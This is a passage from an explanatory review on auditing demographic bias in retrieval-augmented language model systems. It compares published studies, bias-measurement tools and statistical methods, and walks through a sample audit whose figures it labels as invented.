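| Both | Woman only minus man only | −0.015 | −0.022 | −0.022 to 0.024 |
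| Neither | Women's minus men's share of wrong choices | 0.065 | 0.169 | 0.034 to 0.225 |
| One | Correctly chose the woman minus correctly chose the man | 0.006 | −0.038 | −0.038 to 0.027 |
| One | Wrongly chose the woman minus wrongly chose the man | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.000 to 0.004 |

The second row requires some care. Wu and colleagues define this gap using "exact matches" for each group, but the only correct answer in this scenario is "neither", so the formula must be counting wrong choices. Their formula for men's share also has the women's count in the numerator. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the published shares for women and men add up to 1. If the model wrongly chose only the woman *W* times and only the man *M* times, the gap is:

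$$\text{gap}=\frac{W-M}{W+M}$$

With basic retrieval, 58.4% of these wrong choices were women and 41.6% were men, which gives a score of about 0.169. Wrong answers of all kinds also became much more common. The model correctly chose "neither" 52% of the time on its own, but only 22% of the time with basic retrieval.

The other gender gaps are small and vary in direction. In a parallel test of people from inside and outside Europe, retrieval reversed some larger gaps. When both people were relevant, the model alone favoured the non-European by 0.119, but with basic retrieval it favoured the European by 0.029.

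The skew also depended on the settings. In the scenario with two relevant people, BM25 tended to favour women and the embedder E5-large favoured men. Retrieving one passage produced a strong lean towards women, which mostly disappeared with five. A larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 leaned more towards men. The published question templates list the man first, so unless the researchers shuffled the options, a tendency to pick the first or second option would look like a gender preference.

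### Does position matter to a model that reads every passage?

A language model processes every passage in its prompt, so Dehghan and McDonald give each retrieved passage an exposure of 1, whatever its rank.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the order of the passages still affects the answer. They gave the model the correct articles about a relevant woman and a relevant man, and changed only which came first. The gap was −0.133, a clear lean towards men, when the man's article came first, and −0.009 when the woman's did. In a system that compresses the passages before the model reads them, the gap was −0.188 with the man's article first and 0.000 with the woman's first.

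Averaging the gap over the two orders removes the effect of position and leaves the model's existing lean. For the basic system the average is −0.07, and putting one gender's article first moves the gap by about 0.06 in that gender's favour. The two effects were therefore about equally strong, and they cancelled out only when the woman's article came first.

Giving every passage equal weight fairly describes what the model received, but not what influenced it. Weights designed for human readers are no better justified, because nobody has shown that a model's use of passages declines with rank at the same rate. An auditor can avoid choosing between these weightings by running each request with the passages in several orders and reporting how much the answers change.

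### Exposure, utility and attribution

Dehghan and McDonald (2026) add two measures of what happens after the model receives a passage. Utility is the improvement in the answer's accuracy when the model gets that passage and no other. If *A₀* is the accuracy without retrieval and *A_d* the accuracy with passage *d*, then:

$$u(d)=\max(A_d-A_0,\;0)$$

For attribution, a separate language model scores a passage 1 if it entails the answer (the answer must be true if the passage is) and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers add up each measure by group and divide each group's sum by the total for all groups.

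Suppose the model scores 20 for accuracy without retrieval, and the retriever returns five passages:

| Passage about | Accuracy with this passage | Utility | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man | 26 | 6 | 1 |
| A man | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| A man | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| A woman | 28 | 8 | 1 |
| A woman | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Passages about women have 40% of the exposure, 44% of the utility and 33% of the attribution. The last passage made the answer worse, but the formula records this as zero, so it can't show whether one group's passages do more harm. The attribution test also works less well for lists. A biography of Marie Curie doesn't entail a list of five chemists, so an auditor would have to split the list and test each name separately.

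The published experiment divided Wikipedia articles by the age of their topic, their popularity, the age of the article and the first letter of the title, none of which is a demographic category. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both from 2024, generated an article from its title or a title from its article, with and without ten retrieved examples. The accuracy score measured how much of the wording matched the original.

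Retrieval raised average accuracy but often widened the gap between groups. When Gemma wrote geography articles, BM25 retrieval increased the gap between the most and least accurate popularity groups from 8.3 points to 20.8. For geography titles, however, this gap fell from 24.8 points to 13.9.

The alphabetical groups are a useful check on these figures because accuracy has little reason to depend on a title's first letter. For geography articles, the alphabetical gap still grew from 4.0 points to 11.0 with the same model and retriever. There were only 144 geography queries, and the highest of four group averages will always exceed the lowest by some amount, so much of the popularity gap may be noise.

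Dehghan and McDonald also found that a group's share of exposure, utility or attribution could correlate positively or negatively with the accuracy of queries about that group. Each correlation covered only four groups, which is too few to establish a general pattern. The definitions are probably more useful to auditors than the results, and auditors could also apply them to gender or ethnicity.

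### What biased documents do to answers

Retrieval can also make answers more stereotyped without changing who appears in them. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No Free Lunch* by building document collections in which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the documents were biased. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, and two Llama models from 2023 with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

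The models answered BBQ's multiple-choice questions, continued conversations that the researchers scored for toxicity, and predicted whether students had high or low reading scores. In the biased documents for the reading task, every girl had a high score and every boy had a low one. Fairness generally got worse as the share of biased documents rose, and 20% was enough to produce biased answers.

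Biased documents about one category also affected answers about another. Some of GPT-4o's scores on race got worse when the collection contained biased documents about nationality or sexual orientation, even though the documents about race were unbiased. An auditor who checks a collection only for bias in the category being tested could miss this.

Even a collection with no biased documents often made the models less fair than they were without retrieval. This happened with all four models on the reading task and in most BBQ categories. Hu and colleagues found that the models chose "unknown" less often, and they think the documents made the models more confident.

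This matters because of how BBQ scores its ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is always correct:

$$\text{bias}=(1-\text{accuracy})\times(2p-1)$$

Here *p* is the share of the other answers that match the stereotype. If *p* is 70% and the model answers "unknown" 95% of the time, the score is 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02. If it answers "unknown" 80% of the time, the score is 0.08. The bias score has quadrupled, although the model is no more likely to favour the stereotype when it picks someone.

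The design of the clean documents may have contributed. Hu and colleagues made them from BBQ questions that contain enough information to identify a person, and included the correct answer. Each document therefore showed a question with a definite answer, which could have made the model more likely to give one. Adding clean documents whose correct answer is "unknown" would test this explanation.

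### Smaller and larger models

Some models may be better than others at ignoring what they retrieve. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, asked seven models from 2023 and 2024 whether they agreed with 1,000 stereotyped sentences, such as "Blacks never tell the truth". The models answered without retrieved passages and then with passages from web pages or Wikipedia, retrieved by either BM25 or the vector-based Contriever. The table gives the share of sentences that each model agreed with.

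| Model | Alone | Web, BM25 | Web, Contriever | Wikipedia, BM25 | Wikipedia, Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 40.7% | 57.1% | 16.7% | 43.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 37.4% | 39.6% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 15.2% | 25.0% | 15.4% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.7% | 22.6% | 21.0% | 23.1% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2% | 3.6% | 5.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
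| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Retrieval usually increased agreement in the three models with at most 8 billion parameters and reduced it in the other four. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models are worse at handling biased content in the passages. The comparison between Llama 3 8B and 70B is the best evidence for this, because both come from the same family and each agreed with 5.9% of the sentences before retrieval. The sizes of GPT-4o mini and the two GLM models are not public, so their results are less useful for estimating the size at which the effect reverses.

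Zhang and colleagues also report that the choice of retriever mattered little. That is true of most of the models, but Llama 3.2 1B agreed with 16.7% of the sentences when BM25 retrieved the Wikipedia passages and 43.1% when Contriever did.

A small model may also become more likely to answer "yes" to any question when its prompt contains several long passages. The dataset pairs each stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped version, and asking about both would help separate agreement with stereotypes from agreement in general, though neither kind of agreement measures representation.

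### Identity cues in the question

With retrieval, an identity cue in a user's question can also affect the answer by changing which passages the system fetches. Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) ran a counterfactual test of this in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They added each of 21 cues about race, gender, sexual orientation or age to 100 texts, which gave 2,100 pairs of original and altered texts. For each version, the system retrieved four online comments, and a model then classified the text's sentiment.

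In 28.5% of pairs, the cue changed how many of the four comments were toxic. The cue changed the final classification in 18.0% of pairs for Mistral 7B, 30.2% for Llama 3.2 3B and 33.0% for Nemotron 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 that Nvidia released in 2025. Cues about race accounted for nearly half of the changes at both stages. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 21 cues were about race, since a category with more cues has more chances to cause a change.

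Oliveira and colleagues conclude that retrieval was the main cause of the changed classifications, partly because race, sexual orientation, gender and age ranked in the same order at both stages. But the model also receives the cue directly, so its responses could follow that order even if the passages never changed. The three models received the same passages, so the difference between 18% and 33% must come from the models.

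Two further runs would separate these routes. In one, the auditor would add the cue but keep the original passages. In the other, the auditor would keep the original text but use the passages retrieved with the cue. Adding a harmless detail such as "left-handed" would also show how often any extra words change the result.

### Skew in the cited sources

If a system must answer from its passages, changing the ranking should change its citations. Tikoo tested four ranking methods on requests for role models, with 80 trials of GPT-4o mini for each method. The system gave the model five passages from a pool of 50 candidates. A citation counted as correct if it matched one of those passages.

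| Ranking method | Women's exposure | Women's share of citations | Correct citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| By relevance | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| By relevance, with random variation | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| About half the places for women | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Equal exposure for women and men | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Women's share of citations closely followed their exposure, which is good evidence that retrieval caused the skew in this system. It is weaker evidence about other systems, because this model was instructed to name only people in the passages. Women's share of citations was higher than their exposure under all four methods, so the model did not add to the shortage of women.

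Balancing exposure raised women's share of citations from 13% to 63%, but correct citations fell from 86.5% to 61%. Tikoo attributes the fall to the ranker promoting less relevant passages. Balance can improve without this loss. Reserving about half the places raised women's share to 35% with no loss of correct citations. That is 15 points below parity, while balancing exposure overshot parity by 13 points. These results come from one model and 80 trials per method, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger test.

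### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree mostly because they measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted the people whom models named, Zhang and colleagues counted agreement with stereotypes, and Dehghan and McDonald compared the accuracy of answers about different topics. Retrieval could improve one of these measures and worsen another in the same system.

The answer options also affect the measured skew. With retrieval, Hu and colleagues' models chose "unknown" less often, and Wu and colleagues' model chose "neither" less often. Retrieval seems to have made the models more likely to pick a person, which creates more opportunities for bias to appear. A request for one name doesn't let the model abstain, so it can't show this effect.

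Retrieval can affect even a single model differently on two topics. It strengthened Llama 3.1 8B's lean towards men, but when Kim and colleagues ran a second test on political questions, it weakened the model's lean towards liberal answers from −0.85 to −0.50. The political prompt included an instruction to answer "based on the CONTEXT", and the gender prompt did not. That instruction may explain part of the difference, along with the change of topic and document collection.

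A model's starting point also limits how much retrieval can change its score. Llama 3.2 1B agreed with only 2.3% of the stereotyped sentences before retrieval, so it had little room to improve, while GPT-4o mini started at 29.8%. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 8B and 70B started with the same score and then changed in opposite directions. If the larger model did better because it was more capable, today's models may be less affected by biased passages than any tested here, the newest of which dates from 2025.

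## Which software runs these measurements, and how is an audit carried out?

No single program runs every measurement needed to audit a RAG system. Free software can count group words, score text for toxicity and compare the answers that altered prompts produce. The auditor still has to write code that records what the retriever returned and identifies the people in an answer.

### Seven tools compared

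HELM tests models on its own fixed tasks. ROBBIE, which Meta researchers released in 2023, supplies sets of prompts that mention different groups and uses classifiers to score the responses for toxicity and regard. LangBiTe, from 2024, inserts the names of groups into prompt templates and checks each answer against the one the auditor expects.

*LLM BiasScope* (Ghosh and Werner, 2026) presents a web application that shows two models' answers to the same prompt side by side and classifies each sentence as biased or unbiased. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline for measuring bias in models' training text.

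| Tool | Input | Measures | Source of group labels | Default reference | Languages | Latest release or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangFair | The auditor's own prompts | Toxicity, stereotypes, counterfactual tests, classifier fairness | Built-in or custom word lists | Equal shares, for associations | English lists; others need custom lists | Version 0.8.0, January 2026 |
| FairLangProc | Any list of sentences; some measures need an open model | Group word counts, associations, hurtful words | The auditor's word lists | None | Any, for word counts | Paper from 2025 |
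| HELM's code | HELM's own tasks | Representation, associations, toxicity, accuracy | Fixed word lists | Equal shares | English lists | Volunteer maintenance since June 2026 |
| ROBBIE | Fixed prompt sets | Toxicity, regard | Groups named in the prompts | None | English | Paper from 2023 |
| LangBiTe | Prompt templates | Pass or fail against an expected answer | Groups the auditor lists | None | Depends on the templates | Paper from 2024 |
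| LLM BiasScope | Prompts typed into a web page | Share of sentences classified as biased, and type of bias | None | None | English classifiers | Online since 2026 |
| Text-dataset pipeline | Any documents | Distance based on word counts, stereotype detection | Word lists drafted by a model and checked by people | Equal shares | English examples | Paper from 2025 |

Two of these tools suit retrieved passages. The text-dataset pipeline scores existing documents, both individually and as a whole set. FairLangProc's word-count functions were written for generated text, but they accept any list of sentences, so an auditor can also run them on retrieved passages.

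LangFair's toxicity and stereotype functions would also accept passages, but the package has no score for demographic representation. LLM BiasScope analyses the user's prompt as well as the answer, so a user could paste in a passage, but only to check it for biased sentences. HELM, ROBBIE and LangBiTe score only what a model generates. None of the seven calculates each group's exposure in a ranked list.

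The accuracy of the word-count tools depends on their word lists. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *FairLangProc*, demonstrate their word-count function on four sentences, one of which begins "My aunt is baking". The example's female list doesn't include "aunt", so this sentence adds nothing to the count.

Görge and colleagues build their word lists more carefully. A language model proposes words for each group, a program removes those that never occur in the documents, and people check the most relevant of the rest. The rules exclude occupations such as "nurse" because they would build a stereotype into the measurement. They also exclude people's names as too ambiguous, so the lists are unsuitable for answers that consist of names.

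An auditor should also ignore the score range that Görge and colleagues state. They give the maximum for *M* groups as 1/*M*, which is right for two groups, but for the five religions they study the maximum is 0.8, not 0.2.

Ghosh and Werner acknowledge that LLM BiasScope doesn't capture bias through refusal or omission, so a model that declines to answer can look less biased than one that answers. The tool would probably also fail to flag a politely worded list of five engineers who are all men.

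### How LangFair chooses the measures

LangFair comes from the US healthcare company CVS Health. The user supplies a sample of prompts from the product, and the software generates the answers and scores them. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works with black-box access.

Bouchard (2024), in *An Actionable Framework for Assessing Bias and Fairness*, explains how to choose among its measures. The choice starts with the task:

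- For a classifier that makes decisions about people, the auditor compares approval rates if they should be equal across groups. Otherwise the auditor compares error rates, concentrating on people wrongly refused if the decision offers help and people wrongly selected if it imposes a penalty.
- For free text, the auditor always measures toxicity. If the prompts contain words that indicate a group, such as "she", the auditor adds stereotype measures and a counterfactual test.
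- For recommendations, the auditor swaps the group words in the prompts and compares the resulting lists. If the prompts contain no such words, Bouchard considers a fairness assessment "not applicable".

Checking prompts for group words is a poor guide to representation. The prompt "Tell me a story about a nurse" contains none, but the model may still make every nurse a woman. Bouchard acknowledges in a footnote that some risk of stereotyping remains in such cases. The automatic mode described in *LangFair* runs the stereotype measures on free text whether or not the prompts mention a group.

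The rule for recommendations is a bigger problem because it doesn't cover the people whom the system recommends. If a user asks for "five experts on flooding" and gets five men, the rule requires no test. The rule makes sense for a system that recommends shoes, which could treat only the customer unfairly.

Bouchard limits the framework to products whose prompts the auditor can sample. It can't cover the worst cases for a general chatbot, whose users might type anything.

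An auditor should record which version of LangFair produced a score. *Recent Releases of LangFair*, from the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, shows that version 0.6.8 added missing words to the lists for detecting and swapping group terms, so the same prompts could produce different results in earlier versions. In mid-November 2026, the index still showed version 0.8.0, released ten months earlier, as the latest.

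### Six use cases, very different scores

Bouchard tested whether a model's scores on one task carry over to another. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro each completed 1,000 sentences with mild openings, completed 1,000 with openings from a set labelled "challenging", and summarised 1,000 conversations. Each model answered every prompt 25 times, producing 25,000 answers per task.

| Model and task | Toxic answers | Prompts with at least one toxic answer | Stereotypical association | Answers classified as gender stereotypes | Similarity after swapping gender |
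|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, challenging openings | 43.7% | 57.8% | 0.394 | 14.8% | 0.705 |
| GPT-3.5, mild openings | 0.6% | 1.8% | 0.402 | 7.3% | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5, summaries | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.334 | 21.3% | 0.912 |
| Gemini, challenging openings | 15.8% | 73.4% | 0.337 | 12.5% | 0.545 |
| Gemini, mild openings | 0.4% | 4.8% | 0.302 | 3.3% | 0.521 |
| Gemini, summaries | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.317 | 14.0% | 0.801 |

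GPT-3.5 produced toxic answers about 73 times as often with challenging prompts as with mild ones, so a toxicity score for the model means little without the prompts used to measure it.

The two toxicity measures also rank the models in opposite orders on the challenging openings. GPT-3.5 gave nearly three times as many toxic answers as Gemini, but they came from fewer prompts. The overall share of toxic answers matters more to a deployer who shows each user one answer, while the number of prompts with at least one toxic answer matters more if users often regenerate answers many times.

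For both models, the stereotype classifier flagged summaries more often than either kind of sentence completion. Bouchard read the highest-scoring outputs of each task and found no cause for concern in the summaries, but several of the completions were offensive. An auditor who relied on the classifier alone would have investigated summarization instead of sentence completion.

Association scores varied much less. Bouchard calls them low compared with earlier work, but the worst possible score with two genders is 0.5, and these scores are 60% to 80% of that.

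Bouchard also found that swapping gender words changed Gemini's answers more than GPT-3.5's. The similarity score doesn't subtract the variation between answers to an unchanged prompt, so Gemini's answers may simply have varied more from run to run. Content filters also complicate the comparison, because they removed about 38% of GPT-3.5's answer pairs for the challenging openings but only 3% of Gemini's.

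The experiment is a good reason to test a product with its own prompts, even though Bouchard used public datasets and both models are now old. Bouchard didn't include retrieval or count who appeared in the answers.

### An audit from plan to results

Suppose a broadcaster gives its journalists a RAG assistant that searches a directory of academics and suggests three people to interview on a topic. The directory lists each academic's field and, if they chose to give it, their gender.

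The auditors first write down what could go wrong. The assistant might suggest qualified women less often than equally qualified men. Women would then get fewer interviews, and audiences would see fewer of them as experts. The auditors therefore count the people named, not pronouns, and label each person as a woman, a man, non-binary or unknown. They would also like to study ethnicity, but the directory doesn't record it, and they decide that guessing it from surnames would be worse than leaving it out.

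The auditors choose the reference distribution before they see any results, so that they can't pick whichever one makes the assistant look best or worst. Their main reference is women's share of the profiles relevant to the requests, and their second is equal shares. They decide that a gap of more than five percentage points from the main reference will count as a problem. They date the plan and give a copy to someone outside the team.

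The auditors draw 400 requests at random from the assistant's logs, remove personal details and leave the spelling mistakes in. They separately score requests that already specify a gender, such as "a female economist who can talk about rent". If the assistant had not launched yet, they could ask journalists to write requests for their current stories. They don't add words such as "diverse", which real users seldom include.

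The auditors send each request in a new conversation and save the ranked passages, the full text given to the model, the answer and its citations. They also save the date, the model version, the settings and a copy of the directory. They then repeat the requests with retrieval switched off.

A program labels the gender of each named person by matching the name to the directory and copying the gender recorded there. Two people independently check a random sample of the results from every stage, including names the program couldn't match. Some unmatched names may belong to real academics outside the directory, and others to people the model invented. The auditors count the invented people separately.

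When computing the scores, the auditors count a profile once for every request it is relevant to, so common topics carry more weight, as they do in the assistant's real use. All figures in this table are invented.

| Stage | Women | Men | Unknown | Women's share of women and men | Distance from relevant profiles | Distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant profiles | 2,880 | 5,120 | 200 | 36% | 0 | 0.14 |
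| Retrieved passages | 1,216 | 2,584 | 200 | 32% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Experts named | 276 | 874 | 50 | 24% | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Sources cited | 253 | 847 | 40 | 23% | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Experts named without retrieval | 231 | 869 | 100 | 21% | 0.15 | 0.29 |

Women's share falls by four percentage points at retrieval and by another eight when the model chooses three people from the ten passages. The resulting gap among the experts it names is well over the plan's limit. Most of the gap arises after retrieval, so replacing only the retriever would probably not bring it under the limit. The passages may still help, since women's share was lower without them.

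The raw counts let readers check how much the unknown labels could change the result. Women's share would be 27% if all 50 unlabelled experts were women and 23% if all were men, both well below 36%.

The table leaves out non-binary academics. Suppose they have 12 of the relevant profiles and the assistant never named any of them. Including them would barely change the distance, so the auditors state in the text that the assistant named none. They add that chance could explain this, since 1,200 suggestions made in proportion to the relevant profiles would include only about two non-binary academics.

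The auditors also report how many different women the 276 mentions refer to, because ten famous women who appear repeatedly would be a different result from 200 who appear once or twice. The auditors then break the results down by topic and give women's exposure in the ranked passages under two sets of position weights.

Auditors can check for differences in treatment by adding a male or female journalist's name to each request and using LangFair to compare the resulting lists of experts. One of LangFair's measures, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of names that two lists share by the number of distinct names across both. Two lists of three experts with two in common score 2/4, or 0.5. As in any counterfactual test, the auditors compare this score with the score for repeated runs under one name.

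The auditors publish a report with the scores, the plan, the counts, the error rates from the hand checks, the software versions and any departures from the plan. They also keep the assistant's answers so that someone else can apply better labels later without running the assistant again.

### The end of Perspective API

The audit above counts people, so it needs no toxicity score. Audits of how texts describe groups often need one, and many have relied on Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February, so an auditor who doesn't already have access can't use the service in its remaining weeks.

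*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, as HELM did. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to reproduce those scores by scoring the texts again.

Toxicity scores from Jigsaw's model were already difficult to reproduce because Jigsaw retrained it without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues describe a test in which researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on HELM's toxicity benchmark, even though the models' answers had not changed.

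The service also read only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. An auditor who submitted whole biographies would have received scores for only their opening sentences.

The main replacements have problems of their own:

- Detoxify is open software, so an auditor can save a copy and keep using the same version. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities.
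- OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories. OpenAI can change the model behind the service's name, which would recreate the problem with Perspective.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take a written definition of harmful content as part of the prompt. An auditor can adapt the definition to the audit, but has to publish it, because a different wording may produce different scores.

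LangFair will keep working after the shutdown because its four built-in toxicity classifiers, two of them from Detoxify, are open models. But a toxicity classifier can't replace a bias detector. When Ghosh and Werner tested a Detoxify model on 1,000 sentences, it marked every one as biased, including the 441 that weren't. This may be partly due to how they converted its scores into labels, but they chose a different classifier for their own tool.

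Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed, reported versions. They also released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. An auditor can run a new classifier on the same texts to see how its scores differ from Perspective's, which helps when comparing a new audit with an earlier one. Close agreement wouldn't show that the new classifier is accurate, since it might repeat Perspective's mistakes. In Jigsaw's early tests, for example, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. A classifier with that fault would penalise a model just for mentioning gay people.

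Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published a lot about it, so a closed service with fewer documented faults isn't necessarily better.

Any outside service can create the same dependence, including a model judge that its developer updates or retires. Outside services also pose a privacy risk. Ghosh and Werner warn that LLM BiasScope sends users' text to outside companies for processing. A broadcaster's request logs could reveal unpublished stories. Auditors with sensitive prompts have good reason to run an open classifier on their own computers, even if a commercial service is slightly more accurate.

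## How far can the scores be trusted?

A score is unreliable if it changes when the auditor repeats the measurement, and invalid if it measures something other than what the auditor reports, even if it stays the same each time. Collecting more outputs makes a score more reliable but not more valid. For example, a word list that misses half the women mentioned in a model's answers will still miss half of them in a million answers.

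### A balanced model rarely scores zero

Suppose a model is equally likely to invent a woman or a man whenever it writes about a doctor. In 100 independent stories, the number of women will usually differ from 50 by chance. If women's share is *p* and there are *n* independent stories, the 95% margin of error is about:

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true share is 50%, a sample of 100 stories has a margin of error of 9.8 percentage points, so chance alone can easily produce any result from about 40% to 60%. Halving the margin requires four times as many stories.

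Chance also inflates distance scores, as it does for rare professions in HELM's association measure. Distances can't be negative, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out, and this perfectly balanced model would average about 0.04 over many runs of 100 stories. For *k* groups with equal true shares, the average score from chance alone is roughly:

$$0.4\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{n}}$$

In an audit of ten groups with 100 outputs, a model with no skew would therefore have a measured distance of about 0.12. The inflation shrinks as the real skew grows. If women's true share is 55%, the average score from 100 stories is 0.058 instead of the true 0.05, and at 60% it is 0.101 instead of 0.10.

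Inflation also distorts comparisons between models with different numbers of outputs. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, generated 30 texts per occupation with Llama 2 models and 64 with Google's PaLM models. One of their scores is the absolute difference between the male and female shares, which is twice the total variation distance. A balanced model would average about 0.14 on this score with 30 texts and 0.10 with 64. Averaging over their 40 occupations doesn't remove this inflation, because chance pushes every occupation's score upward.

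An auditor can use simulation to check whether a score could be due to chance. The auditor draws thousands of random samples from the reference distribution, each the same size as the audited set of outputs, then scores them and checks whether the model's score is higher than nearly all of theirs. With 100 outputs and two groups, a distance of 0.07 would not be unusual even for a model that matched the reference distribution.

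### Many outputs from few prompts

The margin above assumes independent outputs, but outputs from the same prompt tend to be alike. If a model makes nearly every midwife a woman, the fiftieth story about a midwife adds very little information. With *m* outputs per prompt and a correlation of *ρ* between outputs from the same prompt, *n* outputs are worth only this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

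If an auditor runs 20 prompts 50 times each and *ρ* is 0.2, the 1,000 outputs give about as much information as 93 independent ones. The margin of error around 50% is therefore 10 points, instead of the 3 points expected from 1,000 independent outputs. Running each prompt 100 times would raise the effective number only to 96. Running 40 prompts 50 times each would also produce 2,000 outputs, but would raise the effective number to 185.

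The auditor doesn't need to know *ρ* to calculate a proper margin. An alternative is to resample by prompt:

1. Draw 20 prompts at random from the 20, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the outputs for each prompt drawn, and recalculate women's share.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

With very few prompts, this range tends to be too narrow. If several requests to a RAG system retrieve the same documents, it is safer to resample whole topics.

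Lum and colleagues treat their prompts as fixed, which is legitimate, but their margins of error don't account for how the scores might vary with other prompts they could have used.

### Testing many groups

An auditor who runs independent tests on 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm if the model treats all the groups alike. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The auditor sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the *i*-th of *m* with 0.05 × *i*/*m*, and reports every result up to the last one whose *p*-value is at or below its threshold.

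Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) had eight models score invented candidates whose surnames suggested an elite or an ordinary background in Chile. In academic selection, Llama 4 Maverick scored candidates with elite surnames half a point higher, with a *p*-value of 0.0099. This was one of 32 such comparisons, one for each model in each of four kinds of decision, and after correction the *p*-value was 0.316.

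A non-significant result doesn't establish balance, because the sample may be too small to detect a gap. Abdullah X therefore also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any gap larger than a preset limit, here 0.10 standard deviations. Five models passed. GPT-5.4 Nano showed no significant gap but failed because its confidence interval ran from 6.9 points against elite surnames to 4.4 points in their favour.

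### Changing the wording or the settings

Small changes in wording can change a score more than chance does. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, tested this on BERT with sentence templates that researchers considered neutral, such as "This is the ___". They used each template to measure the gender associations of 20 random sets of occupations. The correlations between templates were often very weak and sometimes negative, which means that different templates often ranked the sets in different orders. "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words, had a slightly negative correlation. Results were more stable when the team used BERT's vector for the inserted word instead of its vector for the whole sentence.

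Like BERT, newer chatbots can be sensitive to wording. When Eloundou and colleagues tested ChatGPT, replacing "5" with "some" in a request removed a difference between the answers given to two users. An auditor can test several wordings of each request and include the resulting variation in the margin of error.

Temperature made little difference to Finkley and colleagues' animal stories, but it could matter more elsewhere, because a model set to a temperature of zero always chooses the most probable word. Scores may also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning lowers bias on some tests, so an audit with reasoning switched off may not describe a product that uses reasoning.

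Auditors often leave such checks until last, when money is short. Abdullah X had planned to repeat the runs, change the language of the prompts, and compare two companies hosting the same model. The plan was to cancel all three checks if spending passed $6.75, and spending reached $7.10.

### Do bias measures agree with one another?

Much early research measured bias in word embeddings, which store one vector per word. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) checks, for instance, whether male words are closer than female words to words about careers. For a word *w*, a list *A* of career words and a list *B* of family words:

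$$s(w)=\underset{a\in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,a)-\underset{b\in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,b)$$

The cosine is higher for vectors that point in similar directions. Suppose "he" has an average cosine of 0.40 with career words and 0.30 with family words, and "she" has 0.30 and 0.45. Then *s* is 0.10 for "he" and −0.15 for "she", and the difference of 0.25 indicates a stereotypical association. The full test adds up *s* for a list of male words and for a list of female words, then compares the two sums.

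Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, asked whether less biased embeddings produce fairer software. They made embeddings more or less biased, either by removing up to 5% of the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They then used these embeddings to train hundreds of models to work out whom pronouns refer to in English, or to detect hate speech in English and Spanish.

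The researchers found no correlation with WEAT that held across tasks. For pronouns, the correlation was moderate and positive with one type of embedding (word2vec) and absent with another (fastText). For English hate speech, one measure of the gender gap correlated positively with WEAT when the researchers moved the vectors and negatively when they changed the training text. In Spanish, gender bias showed no positive correlation under any condition.

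Mismatched word lists may explain part of this. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT lists taken from the application tests. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed low or absent for hate speech. Even when WEAT was zero, a gap of around 0.1 remained in the pronoun system's accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1.

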